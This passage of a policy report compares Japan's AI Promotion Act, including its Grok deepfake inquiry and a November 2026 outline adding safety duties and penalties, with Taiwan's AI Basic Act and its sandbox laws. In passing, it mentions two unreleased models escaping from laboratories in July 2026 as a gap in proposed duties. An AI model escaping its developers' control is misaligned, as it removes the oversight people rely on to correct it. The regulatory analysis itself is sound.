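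xAI also announced that it would block users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in places "where it's illegal", without naming the places. Under that policy, people's protection depends on the binding law where the user is, and guidance from a government would make no difference.

The changes did not solve the problem. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI were still allowing users to create sexualised deepfakes despite the new safeguards, according to *Grok's sexualized deepfakes violate Canada's privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026). Users had generated more than 1.8 million of them worldwide in ten days early in the year. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok's sexual images (ITmedia NEWS, *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴* (2026)). The EU has banned AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images. The Japanese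 government does not appear to have published X's answers or issued formal guidance, so there is no sign that its inquiry achieved more than these foreign cases.

### The AI Safety Institute

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, more than a year before the Act. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO. The institute works with about a dozen government bodies and five public research organisations. It drafts standards, studies how to evaluate AI safety, and has published guides to such evaluation and to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also works with similar institutes abroad and leads joint testing in an international network of institutes.

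Japan's AI Safety Institute is a technical body and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In its first Basic Plan, the government promised to strengthen the institute greatly, using Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark. Officials plan to roughly double the staff, according to the Cabinet Office's July slides. The Japanese company TIMEWELL describes the goal as about 200 people, the size of the British institute. The two accounts are compatible if the doubling is only a first step.

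More staff would help with testing but, as in Britain, would not give the institute a right to see companies' models.

### From a new plan to a bill with penalties

At first the government responded to the rapid advance of AI with more guidance. On 31 March 2026 two ministries issued a new version of their AI guidelines for business, which covered AI agents and AI in robots for the first time. On 14 July the cabinet replaced the Basic Plan it had adopted less than seven months earlier. The cabinet acted amid rapid changes, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and called for stronger defences against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026).

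*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) keeps the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It also commits ministries to reviewing their rules and systems, including those under the AI Promotion Act.

That review has considered both loosening rules and adding them. On 22 October a new council under the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, first met. Its agenda included whether AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professions, and how to treat contracts that AI agents make. The government gave companies until 30 October to report rules that obstruct AI, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026). On 28 October a separate working group began to discuss binding rules for highly capable AI.

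The working group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. None represents consumers or victims. Even so, the group moved quickly towards regulation. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), members thought that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others. One suggested that it might be time to require some disclosures by law.

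On 18 November the group produced an outline, which the same site's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) sets out in detail. The table compares the outline with the current law.

| Matter | AI Promotion Act now | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary guidelines | A legal duty for providers of highly capable AI |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | A duty to report |
| Government questions | Companies can ignore them without penalty | Penalties for refusing to answer |
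| Power to intervene | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then binding orders |
| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |

The outline would also expand the AI Safety Institute's role in law. It is otherwise narrow, covering only AI that could cause serious disruption through cyberattacks, through terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or by behaving unexpectedly. The group rejected a general law on AI risks and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI. Companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably not have the same duties, because the group expects the model's provider to make it safe. Foreign companies would be covered if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent.

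A company that offered a powerful model in Japan without checking whether it could help hackers would face no penalty for that omission alone. The government could demand a report, recommend tests and then order them, and the company would be penalized only if it refused to report or disobeyed the order. South Korea uses a similar sequence for its largest models, with fines too small to trouble a big developer. The Japanese group has not yet proposed a maximum penalty, so it is too early to judge whether Japan's penalties would be stronger.

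It has also left open which models count as highly capable. EU and California law both start from the amount of computing used in training, but one member of the group expected that amount to fall and wanted tests of what a model can do. A gap that could matter more is that the proposed duties may not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory, because they fall on companies that provide AI services used in Japan. Two such escapes in July 2026 have already raised this problem in the EU.

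On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill along these lines, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finalise it early and submit it to the Diet. The bill would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious incidents, according to the Chinese site IT Home (2026), citing the news agency Kyodo. Until it passes, companies have no such duties under the Act.

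### Do companies disclose more when nobody can fine them?

Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue that it gives regulators more information than penalties do, because a company that expects a fine will disclose as little as it can, while one that expects advice may explain what went wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that Japanese companies value their reputations highly, so the prospect of a public rebuke may be enough to make them cooperate.

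Japan's own record is mixed at best. Companies cooperate when they can influence policy. On 11 November six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave evidence to the working group. But the Cabinet Office withheld the written submissions of two of the six, OpenAI and the Japanese developer Sakana AI, from publication. Those two companies may have told officials a good deal in private, which is part of the case for voluntary cooperation, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

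After a harm, companies have less to gain from talking to the government. X had not answered the Cabinet Office when Onoda spoke in January. The working group wrote in its outline that some companies had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16. It did not name the companies or the inquiries, so the government missed a chance to use the public rebuke that was supposed to give the Act its force.

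The evidence for voluntary cooperation is better in Britain, where companies that grant access benefit because the institute's specialists find dangerous abilities the developers may have missed. An official asking about a scandal offers no such benefit. The EU's experience also supports using legal powers for difficult questions, since OpenAI and Anthropic answered formal requests after their voluntary disclosures had fallen short.

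The Japanese evidence counts against relying on goodwill alone, because it comes from a government that wanted the voluntary approach to work. It does not prove that penalties always produce better information. The replies the EU receives are not public either, and a company can answer a formal request with thousands of unhelpful pages.

Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. It supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google opposed any duties before a product's release and wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to demand no more than it needed and to apply the rules equally to foreign companies, so that Japanese ones did not bear the whole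 cost. Anthropic and Google already have to meet similar duties in the EU and California, so a Japanese law would cost them less than it would cost a domestic firm.

The indirect penalty also addresses the main argument for voluntary cooperation, because a company that reported a failure honestly would not be penalized for the failure itself and so would have less reason to hide it. The company could still be ordered to change its product, and it might worry about lawsuits if the report became public. The working group has promised to consider how to protect trade secrets, but Japan has not yet decided how much of the companies' reports to make public.

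The Act's review clause, which requires the government to examine how the law is working and to act if necessary, made this change of course easier. The working group cites the unanswered inquiries as one reason for binding rules, along with growing fears of AI-assisted attacks and the example of laws abroad. Officials learned from the voluntary law, but through companies' refusals and after more than a year in which the Act did not require them to report serious incidents.

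## Taiwan: an AI basic act and its experimentation laws

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, like Japan's AI law, puts almost no duties on companies and sets no penalties. Unlike Japan's law, it directs government agencies to give priority to new technology, within certain limits, when existing rules get in the way of AI. The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed the Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

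### How the instruction changed

The National Science and Technology Council, which funds research, published the first government draft in July 2024. It asked agencies to interpret existing rules so as "not to hinder" new technologies and services, as long as they respected the draft's basic principles. Chang Chung-hsin, a copyright scholar at Soochow University, quotes the clause in an article on the draft, *人工智慧基本法草案中之著作權議題探討* (2024).

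The cabinet, called the Executive Yuan, adopted a revised draft without the clause on 28 August 2025. Bills from members of parliament brought it back in a stronger form. Ko Ju-chun of the opposition Kuomintang, who led the legislation according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025), proposed with 36 colleagues that agencies should "give priority to guaranteeing" new technologies and services. They argued in their explanatory note that AI research would inevitably conflict with traditional laws on matters such as training data and liability. The governing Democratic Progressive Party has no majority in the Legislative Yuan, so the opposition could restore the clause.

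Article 11 of the enacted Act kept most of Ko's wording. Where rules conflict, it makes "promoting the provision of new technologies and services" the "priority principle", provided the result complies with the seven basic principles in Article 4.

| Matter | Draft of July 2024 | Cabinet draft of August 2025 | Act of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules that conflict with AI | Interpret them so as not to hinder new technology | No such clause | Promoting new technology has priority |
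| Gaps in old rules, until ministries revise them | Sector ministry interprets the law with the science council | Sector ministry consults the digital ministry | Sector ministry consults the science council |
| Liability rules for research before a product is in use | Exempt | Exempt, except for real-world tests and products | Same as the cabinet draft |

The EU's innovation principle has a similar aim, but officials apply it when preparing new laws, while Taiwan's instruction applies to existing ones.

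### What an agency can do with it

If a transport rule requires every bus to have a driver, and officials have always taken this to mean a person at the wheel, Article 11 would give them a reason to accept someone who supervises the bus from a control room, provided they were satisfied that it was safe. But if a statute required a licensed person in the driver's seat, officials could not interpret it to allow remote supervision. The company would need an exemption, or parliament would have to change the law.

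Unlike an exemption for a trial, a new interpretation helps every company in the market. It has no end date, and Article 11 does not require the agency to monitor the results or the companies to insure themselves. It also gives companies less legal protection than an exemption, because an agency's view of a statute does not bind Taiwanese courts. A bus operator that relied on a generous interpretation could still lose a case brought by an injured passenger.

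Chang doubts that Article 11 can do much even within these limits. In *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), a later article on the enacted text, Chang points out that Article 11 does not make clear which rules are "relevant regulations" and which are "other regulations". Taiwan's general law on legislation already settles most conflicts by giving a special rule priority over a general one on the same matter. A basic act sets out policy for ministries to put into ordinary statutes, so Chang argues that it cannot override a more specific law.

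This is probably right about clear conflicts between statutes. But officials also routinely choose between two reasonable interpretations or decide how strictly to apply their own regulations. The instruction could matter a good deal in those decisions, and few people outside the agency might notice.

Chang asks, as an example, whether the National Central Library could use student theses to train a language model on the ground that new technology has priority. Taiwanese law requires the library to let visitors read master's and doctoral theses on its premises, even if the author objects to publication. Chang would like to think the library could not, because this would breach the basic principles. But those principles do not mention copyright. One group of legislators had proposed adding intellectual property to them, and Ko's side accepted the idea in a later motion, but the final text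 did not include it.

The principles are also so broad that an official can cite safety or privacy to refuse a product, or the priority for innovation to allow it. The Act does not specify how serious a risk must be to override that priority.

Article 18 contains a second rule about existing law, which is easier to apply. Agencies must review their regulations and finish any new legislation, amendment or repeal within two years, by January 2028. Until then, where existing law has no provision on a matter, the sector ministry consults the science council and interprets the law in line with the Act. This covers gaps, such as when a licensing rule was written without software in mind, but it does not let ministries ignore a rule that covers the case.

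### The two experimentation laws

Taiwan already had laws for cases that interpretation cannot solve. In 2018 it promulgated two that create exemption sandboxes, one for financial technology and one for unmanned vehicles (self-driving cars, drones and ships).

The financial law was necessary because Taiwan's Banking Act makes it a crime for non-banks to transfer money abroad for customers. Advice from a regulator could not have protected a start-up from prosecution. Under the 2018 law, the Financial Supervisory Commission decides on an application within 60 days and can suspend named rules, including some criminal provisions, during the trial. It cannot suspend the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. A trial can last up to a year, or up to three years if the law needs changing.

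The clearest success is in money transfers for migrant workers, many of whom could not easily get to a bank during opening hours and sent wages home through illegal channels. In 2019 the commission let two companies, EMQ and Welldone, test small transfers abroad. In January 2021 the Legislative Yuan amended the law on electronic payments so that companies other than banks could get a licence for this service. The amendment removed a barrier and put the service under permanent supervision, much as South Korea did with delivery robots.

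The financial law also addresses a complaint from Korean companies that successful trials do not lead to changes in the law. If the commission concludes from a trial that a statute should change, it must send a draft amendment to the cabinet within three months after the trial ends, though parliament still decides whether to pass it.

Few companies used the scheme, however. The commission approved fewer than a dozen experiments in the first three years, far fewer than South Korea's broader sandboxes approved in theirs. Critics blamed the paperwork and the cost of running a trial with few customers. The commission later opened a simpler route for licensed financial firms whose ideas needed no statutory exemption. Banks then needed the sandbox less, which suggests that their main obstacle had often been uncertainty or the regulator's own rules.

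Under the vehicle law, the Ministry of Economic Affairs approves trials of up to a year and can extend them, to a total of four years if a statute needs changing. In 2020, a company tested a driverless bus late at night in the bus lanes of a main road in Taipei. Each permit covers a particular route and vehicle, so a successful trial does not let the operator, or anyone else, start a service elsewhere.

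Too few trials have taken place under the two laws to show how often relaxed rules lead to harm. Unlike Article 11, though, the laws provide a file on each exemption that records who used it, on what conditions and with what result. An agency that relaxes a rule by reinterpreting it has no such file unless it decides to keep one.

### The safeguards in the Act

The seven principles are sustainability, human autonomy, privacy, security, transparency, fairness and accountability. They guide the government in promoting AI and do not create rights that a person could enforce in court.

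The act requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to draw up a framework for classifying AI risks in line with international standards. Each sector ministry must then write risk-based rules for its field and help companies write their own codes of conduct. Ministries must use existing legislation to restrict or ban AI that breaks the law by endangering lives or property, discriminating, or misleading the public. Public bodies that use AI must assess its risks and adopt internal controls.

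One provision comes close to regulating companies directly. If a sector ministry and the digital ministry classify a product as high-risk, it must carry clear cautions or warnings. The Act sets no penalty for leaving them off. Li and Hsiung write in *AI Watch*, a guide published by the law firm White & Case, that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector.

For high-risk uses, Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. This could help someone whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejects, but until the government writes the rules, the applicant has to rely on laws that existed before the Act.

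Article 17 exempts research and development before an AI system is in actual use. The 2024 draft had a broader exemption, and the Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal campaign group, warned that a company could escape responsibility by claiming its product was still being tested. The cabinet narrowed the exemption, and the Act keeps the narrower version. A company now loses the exemption when it tests AI in a real environment or uses its research to provide a product or service. An experimental model that escapes from a laboratory doesn't clearly fit either case, and the EU's AI Act has the same problem.

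### A science council or a digital ministry

The science council wrote the first draft of the AI basic act. In February 2025 the cabinet handed the work to the digital ministry, because AI raised questions of national security and high-risk uses and the ministry was responsible for AI risk and data governance. The cabinet's draft named no lead authority, but legislators insisted on one and chose the science council.

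They also created a national AI committee, which the premier chairs. It must meet at least once a year, and immediately in an emergency. In a written report to a joint committee meeting in May 2025, the cabinet had argued that existing arrangements between ministries could handle a major incident.

The choice of the science council affects how ministries fill gaps in old law, since they must now consult a body whose main work is to promote research. The council also develops AI. In 2024 it released TAIDE, a language model for Taiwan built on Meta's Llama 2, and said that users need not worry about copyright because it had permission for all the data. Chang disputes this, since Meta had trained Llama on publicly available material without obtaining permission for all of it. At a seminar that July, at least one organisation that had licensed its data to TAIDE for non-commercial use was concerned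 that the data was in a commercial version. This record would make the council an awkward adviser on whether copyright law has a gap that favours developers.

The digital ministry would not have been a neutral choice either, since its spring 2026 report to parliament lists promoting the AI industry first among its four main lines of work. But it runs a centre for testing AI products and deals with cybersecurity, so it is better placed to judge whether a product is safe. After the vote, Chuang and Kuo reported in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations* that it was still unclear which of the two should manage the detailed rules.

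In practice, the science council leads and provides the committee's staff, the digital ministry writes the risk framework, and the sector ministries make and enforce the rules. A company whose product spans health and finance may therefore deal with several ministries, and so may a person it harms. The premier's committee can settle disputes between ministries, but it has no power to inspect companies itself.

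### Objections and the first year

The Judicial Reform Foundation criticized the 2024 draft most fully, comparing it to "a train that only accelerates without any deceleration system". It wanted the act to give people enforceable rights, as Taiwan's basic law on education does for students and teachers, and to include a list of banned uses like the EU's. It also objected that the draft named no lead authority, set no deadline for revising old laws (other basic acts allow two or three years), and said only that sector ministries "may" adopt risk standards.

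The final text meets the last three objections by naming a lead authority, setting the two-year deadline and making the sector rules compulsory, but it contains no enforceable rights and no list of bans. Chang, writing about copyright, similarly thinks the Act's biggest flaw is its failure to spell out people's basic rights, rather than its lack of penalties.

The cabinet announced the national committee on 21 May 2026. *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* (Chung, 2026) reports that Premier Cho Jung-tai gave public bodies until July to assess the risks of the AI they use and a year to issue internal rules. Sector ministries have until January 2028 to adopt measures on AI risks in their fields.

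The digital ministry published the first version of its risk classification framework on 7 July. It sets out how sector ministries should identify, assess and respond to risks, with a checklist of possible measures. The framework is mainly a manual for regulators, but the ministry advises companies to read the parts on types of risk and on the government's support for innovation, including what it expects of self-regulation.

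The timing favours developers. Agencies have been able to apply the priority for new technology since January 2026, but the sector rules that should limit it may not exist until two years later. Until then, agencies have only the seven principles and any older law that applies. Letting each ministry use the priority only after it had adopted its risk rules would have been safer, and would have given ministries that want to promote AI a reason to finish those rules quickly.

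Copyright will be an early test of the act. In 2023 Taiwan's intellectual property office said that training a model on large numbers of works involves copying them, and so requires the owners' permission. The economics ministry, which oversees the office, must review copyright law by the 2028 deadline. Chang wants the ministry to publish standard licensing terms and make developers disclose the works they use, and suggests that the government subsidise the licensing fees if it wants to speed up AI development. Developers will probably cite Article 11 and ask for an exception instead.
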